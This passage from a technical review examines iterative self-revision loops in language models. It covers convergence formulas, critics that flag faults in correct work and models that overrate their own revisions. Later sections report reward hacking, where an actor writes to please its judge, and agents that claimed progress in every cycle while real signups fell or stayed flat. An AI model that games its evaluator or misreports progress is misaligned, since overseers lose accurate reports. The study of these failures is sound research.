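The same problem appears in tasks with no explicit revision. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model looked up a word and added its number to a running total. The researchers then changed the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They scored each turn on whether the new addition was right, so an old error didn't automatically make the next turn wrong.

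The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with an error-free history but still got worse as errors increased. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up space in the prompt and contained mistakes. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns helped a lot, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on older information.

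Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. This seems to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose Qwen3 models also used thinking but did much worse. The difference may come from what the models had to read. The adding task left only bare totals in the history, and Sinha and colleagues saw no references to them in the models' reasoning. Cheng and colleagues showed the model a full worked solution and, in the main test, told it to go through the solution step by step. Reasoning may protect a model from old errors it can ignore, but not from an argument it has to work through.

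Models can also build on a bad start in conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one per turn. The 15 models they tested performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. On code and mathematics, models averaged 30.9 when they first offered an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Answers also tended to grow as the models added to their earlier attempts. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from the full instruction.

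An early answer may be wrong because the model lacks information, so the comparison of early and late answers doesn't show that the old answer did the harm. Another of their tests comes closer to showing this. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in a single prompt, and 76.6 when it received them one at a time and the user then restated them all. The model had the complete request in both cases, but in the second its earlier replies were still in the prompt. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the overall drop to models misunderstanding what the user wants. That could explain errors made before the model had all the pieces, but it explains less of the 14-point gap that remained after the user restated them.

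Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of old replies directly, on models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations of this kind, replaced all the model's replies before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, this turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because repeated runs of the same edit sometimes gave different results. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made almost no difference to the average gain, so shorter prompts don't explain the gain.

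The effect depended on the task and the model. Removing the old replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions, but lowered them by 13 points on programming, where earlier code may have been worth keeping. Removing them also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by 15 points. When Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, 32% of the replacements helped, 11% hurt and the rest changed nothing. A reply's recency barely predicted the effect of replacing it.

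### Why a fresh start has to be different

Deleting a failed attempt can recreate the prompt that caused the failure. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied this with six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that called software tools. He measured whether seeing a call fail made the model less likely to write it again:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

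Here $C$ is the prompt before the attempt, $a$ is the failed call, $o$ is the error message, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to writing $a$. A useful failure record would make $G$ positive, but $G$ was negative for all six models. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The failed call's presence in the prompt accounted for 83% of the effect, and the error message for little of it. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls didn't help, but replacing the failed call with a short description, such as a note that an argument was badly formatted, removed 76% of the effect.

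Deleting the failed attempt altogether led to the most repetition, because the models always chose the most probable next token and so produced the same call from the same prompt. With random sampling, a fresh attempt can differ by chance. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, so these figures may not apply to the much larger models in most agents. Still, the precaution takes little effort. A restarted prompt should contain something new other than the failed text.

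### Keeping, filtering or discarding the draft

The choice depends partly on how likely the draft is to be right. Let $p$ be that probability, $r$ the model's success rate when it sees a right draft, $w$ its success rate when it sees a wrong one, and $f$ its success rate with no draft. Keeping the draft in the prompt beats a fresh attempt if

$$pr + (1-p)w > f$$

Given gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2024 scores, $p$ has to be above about 0.62. A draft that a reliable critic has rejected will rarely be that likely to be right. In the pipeline that Yang and colleagues tested, only 14% of rejected drafts were right. For a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which lost little accuracy from seeing a wrong draft, the choice matters less for accuracy and may depend mainly on cost.

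This calculation treats a draft as wholly right or wrong, which suits a mathematics answer better than a long report or an application. If an application has 16 features and one is broken, starting over risks breaking the other 15. Keeping the draft makes sense when most of it is sound and the critic can identify the faulty part. The actor then needs the latest version, but rarely the older failed ones.

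Discarding a failed draft makes sense when the task is short or the draft's whole approach is wrong. The new prompt should still include the task, the requirements and what was learned from the failure, because Yen and colleagues found that losing details of earlier feedback can hurt performance. For the median function, the program could pass on the failed test and the critic's point about lists of even length, but leave out the old code and any critique that quoted it. An agent that has already changed files or sent messages also needs a record of those actions.

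Filtering is most useful when a failed draft contains parts that took a lot of work to produce, such as search results or a long calculation. Selecting those parts with an outside check, such as a test or a source, is safer than relying on the model's own judgement, as both clean-up methods did. The wording of the filtered draft also matters. In one case from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with condensed histories, a summary headed "Answer Identified" led an agent to submit a doubtful answer after two more actions, while the agent with the full history rejected that answer and kept searching for 31 more actions. A filtered draft should therefore mark which findings have passed a check and which are still guesses.

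## Predicting what another round will do

Each round of revision may repair a wrong answer or break a right one. If a builder knows how often each happens, a short formula predicts how accuracy will change over repeated rounds and where it will settle. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for models that revise their own answers without outside feedback.

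### The convergence formula

The formula uses two rates. The confidence level, $CL$, is the chance that a right answer stays right after a round. The critique score, $CS$, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Despite its name, $CS$ measures the combined success of detecting the error, accepting the critique, and fixing the answer.

After a round, the right answers come from two groups: those that were right and survived, and those that were wrong and got repaired. If $Acc_{t-1}$ is the accuracy before round $t$, then

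$$Acc_t = Acc_{t-1} \times CL + (1 - Acc_{t-1}) \times CS$$

Collecting the terms in $Acc_{t-1}$ gives

$$Acc_t = (CL - CS)\,Acc_{t-1} + CS$$

Accuracy settles at the value $U$ that a round leaves unchanged. Putting $U$ on both sides and solving gives

$$U = (CL - CS)\,U + CS \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}$$

Subtracting $U$ from both sides of the second equation shows how fast accuracy gets there:

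$$Acc_t - U = (CL - CS)(Acc_{t-1} - U)$$

Each round multiplies the distance from $U$ by $\alpha = CL - CS$, so after $t$ rounds

$$Acc_t = U + \alpha^t (Acc_0 - U)$$

A model is normally more likely to end a round with a correct answer if it started with one, so $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and the distance shrinks every round.

Suppose a right answer stays right 90% of the time in each round, and a wrong one is corrected 20% of the time. Accuracy then approaches $0.2 / 0.3$, or 66.7%, and each round closes 30% of the remaining gap.

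| First drafts right | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 73.2% | 71.2% | 66.7% |

The same loop can improve a weak set of answers but make a strong set worse. If 50 of 100 answers are right at the start, the first round makes 5 of them wrong and corrects 10 others, leaving 55 right. If 80 are right, it makes 8 of them wrong and corrects only 4 of the other 20, leaving 76 right.

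The limit that Yang and colleagues call an upper bound is one only when the loop's accuracy starts below it. When they asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" about its answers to grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy started above the limit and fell towards it.

Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy reaches its limit. In the example, each further round would break about 7 answers in 100 and repair about 7 others, so accuracy can stay flat while revision is still making correct answers wrong.

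Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the condition for a useful round in another way. A round raises accuracy only if

$$CS > \frac{Acc}{1 - Acc}\,(1 - CL)$$

At 75% accuracy, another round raises accuracy only if the repair rate is more than 3 times the rate at which the loop breaks right answers. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times as high, so a loop that breaks more than 1 in 19 right answers can't raise accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. A builder who moves a loop to a stronger model should measure both rates again, because the stronger model leaves fewer mistakes to repair and more right answers to break.

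### What a perfect stopping check changes

Now suppose a checker that knows the right answer stops the loop as soon as the actor gets there. No right answer goes back for revision, so $CL = 1$ and the limit becomes 100%:

$$Acc_t = 1 - (1 - CS)^t (1 - Acc_0)$$

If the actor still repairs 20% of wrong answers each round but keeps every right one, accuracy rises over three rounds from 50% to 60%, 68% and 74.4%, or from 80% to 84%, 87.2% and 89.8%. The whole difference from the earlier case comes from protecting answers that were already right.

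Yang and colleagues report that Llama3-8B's accuracy rose to 100% when they simulated such a checker. The Feedback Friction study also stopped revising an answer once it was right, but its models left some problems unsolved after ten rounds of good feedback. One likely reason is that some wrong answers are much harder to fix than others, which an average doesn't show.

Suppose 50 of 100 tasks start out wrong, and the actor has a 40% chance per round of repairing each of 25 but can never repair the other 25. The average repair rate in the first round is 20%, as before, and accuracy rises to 60%. But as the repairable tasks get fixed, the impossible ones make up more of what remains, so the next two rounds reach only 66% and 69.6%, and accuracy can never pass 75%. A high repair rate in round 1 is therefore weak evidence about the repair rate in round 8.

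### How well the formula predicts real loops

Yang and colleagues used eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general questions. They ran only some of the 64 pairings because testing them all would have cost too much. They estimated the two rates from a single round, used them to predict the accuracy curve, and compared it with the accuracy they measured over five rounds. In each round they only asked the question again. The predicted and measured curves stayed close in the plots.

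They also tested whether the starting point matters. They supplied Llama3-8B with right or wrong first answers so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and it always ended at about the same accuracy. This is direct evidence that a loop can lower the accuracy of a set of answers that starts out mostly correct. It is less informative about strong models, because a better model or an easier set of tasks would usually change $CL$ and $CS$ too.

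The formula is also consistent with the falling accuracy that Cheng and colleagues saw when gpt-oss-20b kept revising its own answers. On AIME 2024, the model answered correctly 73.1% of the time after a right draft and 17.5% of the time after a wrong one. With those rates, the formula gives a limit of about 39%, well below the model's score with no draft.

Such forecasts are reliable only to the extent that two assumptions hold. The first is that the model is given only its latest answer. In Self-Refine and many later loops, the model is also given its earlier drafts and the criticism of them, so two wrong answers at round 5 may differ in how likely they are to be corrected, depending on what came before. The second is that the rates stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues checked this for one model, Llama3-8B, and found both rates nearly constant over several rounds of re-asking.

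Reitich shows that the rates also depend on the mix of problems. In one experiment, a model solved arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution. Rates averaged over all the problems predicted the new accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points when the test set had the same mix of simple and deeply nested problems. When all the test problems had the same depth of nesting, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Measuring the rates separately for each depth reduced that error to 3.8 points.

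The material in the prompt also matters. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their tests, and broke 28 (8%). When its prompt also included material written by Mistral, another model, it broke 100 (28%). So $CL$ and $CS$ describe a particular loop and set of tasks, and a builder can't copy them from a paper, even if it used the same model.

Total accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring the two rates. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 problems right before self-correction and 183 after one round. Reitich points out that the round could have broken as few as 8 right answers or as many as 17, depending on how many of the 9 wrong ones it repaired.

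A second round lowered the score to 178 out of 200. Under the formula, each change is $\alpha$ times the one before, so losses of 8 and then 5 answers imply that $\alpha$ is 0.625 and that accuracy will settle near 85%. If the second round had lost 7 answers instead, the predicted limit would be 63.5%, so a difference of two answers would change the forecast by more than 20 percentage points.

Recording whether each task was right before and after the round works better, but the forecast still needs a fairly large sample. Suppose a trial breaks 5 of 50 right drafts and repairs 20 of 100 wrong ones, which gives the rates in the worked example. The estimated limit of 66.7% has a standard error of about 10 points. A loop that starts at 80% is predicted to lose 4 points in the next round, with a standard error of about 3.5. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 50 right drafts. A builder whose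 first drafts are usually right should therefore make right drafts a larger share of the trial, even though the loop is meant to fix wrong ones.

### Long chains with unreliable checking

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, used the same mathematics to argue for running many more rounds. They treat each problem as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. There are two states here, correct and incorrect. If $p_{IC}$ is the chance of moving from incorrect to correct in a round and $p_{CI}$ the chance of moving back, the long-run share of correct solutions is

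$$\pi_C = \frac{p_{IC}}{p_{IC} + p_{CI}}$$

This is the limit that Yang and colleagues derived, with $p_{IC}$ in place of $CS$ and $p_{CI}$ in place of $1 - CL$. It depends on the ratio of the two chances, so it can be high even when both are small. If a round repairs a wrong solution only 5% of the time but breaks a right one 2% of the time, the share of correct solutions approaches 71%. If all the solutions start out wrong, about 37% are right after 10 rounds, and the share comes close to 71% only after several dozen.

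The researchers tested this with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. In each round, the model checked its solution step by step, wrote a short report with a verdict, then read the report and wrote a new solution, whether or not the verdict was right. For each problem, the researchers ran 64 independent chains, for up to 80 rounds on the hardest problems, and took the most common final answer.

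The average accuracy of a single chain rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on AIME 2024 and from 74.4% to 83.4% on AIME 2025. Running more chains in parallel can't produce that gain by itself, because these figures are averages over the chains. The long chains also solved five of the nine problems that the model had failed even when the researchers took the most common of 128 separate answers.

| Hard problem | Right answers in single attempts | Right answers late in the chains | Vote correct |
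|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon | 18.1% | 80.2% | Yes |
| Circles in a triangle | 6.3% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Sequence of fractions | 7.5% | 40.2% | Yes |
| Regions of a disk | 7.5% | 20.0% | Yes |
| Point in a pentagon | 0.0% | 25.2% | Yes |
| Minimum of a function | 3.8% | 6.3% | No |
| Rectangles in a 12-sided figure | 0.6% | 0.2% | No |
| Sums of three cubes | 0.6% | 0.0% | No |
| Intersections of two graphs | 0.0% | 0.0% | No |

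Three of the five successes came from votes in which most of the answers were wrong. On the disk problem, only one answer in five was right, but the vote still picked it because the wrong answers were spread over many different numbers. Accuracy on that problem had levelled off, and a long-run share of 20% implies that a round was about four times as likely to break a right solution as to repair a wrong one. Voting works only when a program can check whether two answers are the same, so it wouldn't help with essays or designs. It also fails if the chains produce one wrong answer more often than the right one.

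Flawed criticism can also contain useful information. In the pentagon problem, the model had to find the smallest possible total distance from one point to the five corners and write it as a whole number plus a multiple of a square root. In one check, it estimated the minimum at 70.913 but wrongly concluded that no expression of the required form could equal it. Its next draft gave the correct answer, $38 + 19\sqrt{3}$, which is about 70.91.

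Letting the checks end the loop would have lost much of this. Huang and Yang (2025) built a loop that accepts a solution after it passes five checks in a row and stops trying after ten failures in a row. Liu and colleagues ran that loop on the same nine problems with the same small model, and it solved two. On some problems it stopped too early, and on another it accepted wrong solutions.

They also worked out when false approvals keep most wrong solutions from being fixed. If the model approves a wrong solution 60% of the time and the checks are independent, it will approve that solution five times in a row about 8% of the time ($0.6^5$). If its chance of repairing a wrong solution it has rejected is no higher than 8%, most runs that start wrong will end wrong. The repair chance is far above this level on easy problems, but on the hardest ones it often isn't.

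Huang and Yang used the same loop with stronger models, including leading 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Long cycles of writing, checking and revising can therefore help both strong and weak models, but a weak model needs a design in which one bad verdict doesn't decide the outcome.

It also uses many tokens. One 80-round chain on the pentagon problem used about 10 million, so 64 such chains would use roughly 640 million for a single answer. Even that much computation can't fix the four failures in the table. On three of them, the model almost never found a right answer, in single attempts or in long chains, so voting has few or no correct answers to choose from.

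### When a text stops changing

An abstract or a report has no answer key, so a builder can't measure $CL$ and $CS$ in the same way, but a program can measure how much the text changes in each round. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, ten times each. They prompted it to make the writing clearer and more concise while preserving every claim and number. They used no separate critic, and the model saw only the title and the latest version.

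They measured change by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. At the model's default temperature, the average distance closely followed this curve, where $t = 0$ is the first revision:

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070$$

By this curve, the first revision changes about 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0%, the third 1.6% and the fourth 1.1%. The last term, a floor of 0.7%, represents small changes that continue indefinitely, such as a hyphen added in one round and removed in another.

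Every abstract became nearly stable, which Wu and colleagues defined as two revisions in a row that each changed less than 2% of the text and altered its word count by less than 3%.

| Setting | Average rounds until nearly stable | Average rounds until a revision changed nothing | Unchanged by the tenth revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default temperature | 2.4 | 4.7 (94% of abstracts got there) | 56% |
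| Temperature 0 | 1.4 | 2.6 (all got there) | 92% |

An abstract could come back unchanged from one round and still be edited in a later one. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but the tenth revision still altered 44% of them. Fifteen abstracts from ICML 2020, written before language models were in common use, stopped changing almost as quickly at temperature 0.

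To find out whether the stable versions were better, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the original, the first revision and the tenth in ten of the temperature-0 sets. It preferred the tenth in all ten. On a five-point scale, average clarity rose from 4.0 to 4.7 to 5.0, and conciseness from 3.9 to 4.2 to 5.0. It gave all three versions full marks for technical accuracy.

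This is encouraging, but ten abstracts and one judge model are weak evidence, and language models may share stylistic preferences that human readers don't. The gap between the first and tenth versions is also surprisingly wide, given how little the text changed after the first or second revision. The judge saw none of the versions in between, so the third could have been as good as the tenth.

The set-up also favoured quick convergence. The researchers told GPT-5.5 to leave good sentences alone and avoid needless paraphrase, and they switched off its reasoning. A model that reasons before each revision, or is told to find new weaknesses every time, might keep changing the text for longer.

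A text can stop changing while it still has errors that the model misses or the prompt keeps it from fixing. If an abstract overstates its results and the model doesn't detect this, the overstatement will remain after every round, and here the prompt also told the model to keep every claim. In the formula, a model that returns every answer unchanged has $CL = 1$ and $CS = 0$, so its accuracy never changes. Qwen3 Coder Flash came close to this in the study by Yen and colleagues, where it often resubmitted failing code without changing a character. Small edits are a reasonable sign that another round with the same model and prompt will add little, but they don't show whether the draft is good.

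### Tasks where later rounds keep helping

Later rounds can keep helping when each one gives the model new information. In *TableSeek* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model searches a collection of tables for the one that answers a question. It writes a set of search patterns, and a program ranks the tables by how many patterns they match. The model then looks at the top results and either selects from them or writes new patterns. A search for the capital of Australia might miss the right table because the column is headed "Seat of Government". Once the model sees how similar tables label their columns, it can search for those words.

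The researchers tracked how often the top-ranked table was the right one, using 209 questions and 637 tables. These are the results for Qwen3-30B, where round 0 is the first search:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right table ranked first | 20.1% | 30.1% | 33.0% | 34.0% | 36.4% | 38.3% | 37.8% | 39.2% |

The success rate nearly doubled over seven rounds and levelled off at the eighth. About half of the gain came in the first round and the rest in small steps. Separate runs with this model differed by up to about 2 points in the same round, so the dip at round 6 is probably noise, but the total rise of 19 points is far larger than the variation between runs.

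Another experiment supports the explanation that new information drove the gains. When Tian and colleagues had the model choose once from its first search results, it found the right table for 26.8% of the questions. When it could choose repeatedly from those results but not search again, it found the right table at some point for 27.8%, only 1 percentage point more. With new searches allowed, it found the table for 50.7%.

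New evidence helps a model only if the model can use it. The smaller Qwen3-4B went from 15.3% to 15.8% in the first round and then hardly changed. Qwen3.5-9B started higher, at 30.6%, and stopped improving at 36.8% after five rounds. A builder who tests a loop with a cheap model may conclude that extra rounds are useless, even though a stronger model would benefit from them.

A forecast from the early rounds would also have been too low for Qwen3-30B. Its first two gains were 10.0 and 2.9 points. If each later gain had shrunk in the same proportion, as the convergence formula assumes, the success rate would have settled at about 34%, but it passed that level in round 4. The estimate is rough, but a plausible reason for the miss is that a model that has seen more of the collection is more likely to find the right table in the next round, so its repair rate doesn't have to stay constant.

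## Recognising when revision is making the output worse

A loop can keep editing after it has run out of useful information, and those edits can make the output worse. The convergence formula predicts how far accuracy will fall when revision spoils more answers than it fixes, but it doesn't explain why right answers become wrong. One cause is a failed draft in the prompt, which makes the next draft more likely to repeat its errors. Output can also get worse because the critic finds faults in correct work, the model overrates its own revisions, the actor starts writing to please the critic, or damage builds up over many edits.

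### Critics that find faults in correct work

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* provides the best-known evidence that self-review can lower accuracy. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on grade-school mathematics and on multiple-choice common-sense questions.

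| Model and task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, common sense | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

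The researchers tested all the models except GPT-3.5 on 200 questions per task, so GPT-4 Turbo's final losses amount to two or three answers on each task and could be chance. The falls for Llama 2, and for GPT-3.5 on common sense, are far too large to be chance. The researchers concluded that the models couldn't tell whether their reasoning was right. The common-sense questions usually have several wrong options that look relevant, so asking a model to look for problems can push it from the right option to a plausible wrong one.

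The wording of the request also matters. With a prompt to report any serious problems, Llama 2's mathematics score fell to 43.5% after one round. With a prompt to verify its answer and explain, the score fell only to 58.0% after one round, but to 41.5% after a second.

A weak first prompt can hide this kind of decline. The researchers repeated the Self-Refine task of writing sentences that include a given list of concepts. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, mostly by supplying instructions that the first prompt left out. When the researchers wrote a first prompt that stated the requirements more fully, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and the same revision procedure lowered the score to 75.1%.

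False alarms can be convincing. In one of Tanveer's examples, the actor had correctly counted 17 circles in a geometry problem. The critic argued that there must be fewer, citing a real theorem about triangles, the nine-point circle, and the actor changed its answer to 7. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a Claude Opus critic that solved a grid puzzle correctly and predicted the same row of numbers as the answer under review. It then misread that row, claiming that it contained a 7 when every number was a 6, and stuck to this claim even after the other model quoted the row back. A program that compared the two rows would have shown that they matched.

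When reviewing code, critics tend to invent the same few kinds of fault. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorted the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs. These reasons included requirements the task never stated, unlikely edge cases, imagined crashes, slow performance, rounding errors and off-by-one errors that weren't there. A correct median function could fail review for not handling an empty list, or for sorting the numbers when a faster method exists, even if the task asks for neither.

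As the actor improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the critic's rejections. Suppose a critic rejects 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 100 drafts are wrong, it makes 40 correct rejections and 5 false ones. If only 5 are wrong, it makes 4 correct rejections and 9 or 10 false ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes even though its error rates haven't changed.

### Why stopping at the right answer hides the damage

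In another condition of the 2023 study, the program checked each answer against the answer key and stopped revising once the answer was right. GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but without the key it had fallen to 41.8%. As in the Feedback Friction study and the Seq@K measure, right answers were never sent back for revision, so the score couldn't fall.

Some of the apparent gain may not come from reasoning. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that picked at random from the options not yet tried would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 87.9%, less than 2 points below its actual score with the answer key.

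Reporting the score of the best draft so far also hides decline, because a worse draft later can't lower that score. To detect decline, an experimenter has to send correct drafts through the loop as well as incorrect ones, and score the draft the loop would actually return after each round.

### Whether newer models judge their own work better

A model that revises its own work needs to be able to tell a better answer from a worse one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this ability directly, a year before Jiang's group published the Feedback Friction study. A model wrote several answers to each question. The researchers scored one of them at random, then asked the model to choose the best and scored its choice:

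$$\text{gain from choosing} = S_{\text{chosen}} - S_{\text{random}}$$

The researchers tested 14 models on mathematics, factual knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. In all but two of the tests, the model's choice among its own answers was not reliably better than a random pick. On mathematics, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 36.6% when it chose the answer and 42.5% when the researchers picked at random. GPT-4 Turbo improved only from 93.6% with random picks to 94.3% with its own choices, although a model that is right so often will usually have few wrong answers to reject.

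The models chose correctly much more often when the researchers replaced the wrong answers with obviously wrong ones, for example by multiplying or dividing a number by 100. They could therefore follow the instructions and compare answers, but they had trouble rejecting their own plausible mistakes.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) was more optimistic, concluding that models can correct themselves if the temperature is zero and the prompt doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong. It tested four models and reported no error bars. Those conditions weren't enough for Llama 2 in the 2023 study, which set the model's temperature to zero and told it that the answer might be correct or incorrect.

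Newer models do more of their checking before they finish an answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them in the same answer, even without special training in long reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models can recover from planted errors without mentioning them. This probably leaves fewer mistakes for a separate review to catch.

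Challenging a model can make it abandon a right answer, and a stronger model isn't necessarily safer to question. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), the prompt "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to abandon 4 of 20 right answers, while the models that the paper classes as compliant abandoned none. With only 20 answers, GPT-5.2's true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

### Revisions that the model overrates

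Even if the critic raises no false alarms, a loop can go wrong by accepting revisions that are no better. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models revise their own work for up to ten rounds. The tasks were translation, mathematics, and writing text that contained given concepts. The program accepted a revision only if the model gave it a higher score than the previous version. The researchers then measured how far the model overrated its work:

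$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{model's score}_i - \text{true score}_i)$$

Translation scores ran from −25 (very bad) to 0 (perfect). A graduate student checked 50 Yoruba-to-English translations by each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds.

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

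The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in any model's translations, so the bias grew because the models scored their own work higher. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that were no longer diabetic as one about healthy rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", and raised its own score from −11 to a perfect 0. The human score stayed at −11.

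Keeping only the higher-scoring version can produce such a gap even if the model's scoring doesn't favour its own work. Suppose that ten revisions leave the quality unchanged and that each score contains an independent random error. The program will keep whichever of the 11 versions had the largest upward error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that version will be overrated by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Xu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

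Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, found the same problem in a recent agent tasked with editing a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator calculated signups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, the page size, the number of steps to sign up, and the length of the text. The agent couldn't see the simulator. In each cycle it made a change, and one of three evaluators decided whether to keep it. Each evaluator judged three runs of six cycles.

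| Who decided | Changes kept, out of 18 | Kept changes that lowered signups | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The signup figures are averages over three runs, and the site started at 33.3. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes brought no gain or did harm. In one run, its first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104 by removing steps and adding a clear button. It then added customer testimonials and other standard marketing features, and signups fell to 91, although the agent had recorded six improvements in a row.

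The stronger model read the full files, the changes and its own past verdicts, and was prompted to reject any change without evidence for it. It still rejected three of the eight changes that would have raised signups, but it had no way to know how the simulated visitors would react. When Park and Choi gave it a task with five requirements that it could check in the files, it made no such mistakes.

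This was a small pilot, and the size of the effect depends on how the researchers built the simulator. Signups are also an imperfect measure of success. For example, the stronger model rejected a change that removed email verification. That change raised the signup count but would have let in unverified accounts, and selecting changes by the simulator's signup count would have kept it.

A real case prompted the experiment. An agent had worked on a consumer website for about six weeks and judged its own progress. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

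### Writing for the critic

Even without any training, the actor can also learn what its critic rewards, because it reads the critic's comments and scores in its prompt and adjusts the next draft to fit. If the critic rewards something that readers don't value, the score goes up but the work doesn't get better, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated self-revision on 23 college application essays. One model acted as both author and judge for five rounds, with the same grading guide in both roles. Three people graded each version using that guide, and nobody graded two versions from the same sequence of edits.

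With GPT-3.5, the judge gave the edited essays much higher scores than the human graders did. After the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The judge and the graders agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. For style, detail and depth of ideas, the human scores stopped rising after one round or eventually fell. GPT-4 also overrated its edits, but the human scores for its essays were still rising in the later rounds.

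The researchers also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without seeing the earlier exchange. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from seeing the loop's history and not only from the model's general preferences. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. It was no longer statistically significant when one saw more than the other, but with 23 essays per condition, this doesn't show that the gap had disappeared. Hiding the history doesn't always help either. The models in the study by Xu and colleagues saw only the latest round and still increasingly overrated their work.

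*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) describes a system that uses four agents to list the weaknesses of research papers. The extractor copies limitations stated in the paper, the analyser infers unstated ones, the reviewer writes as a peer reviewer, and the citation agent draws on related papers. A judge model scores their work and sends it back with comments if the score is below 8 out of 10. The table shows the average of the judge's scores for depth, originality, usefulness and range of topics, with GPT-4o mini in every role.

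| Agent | No feedback | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
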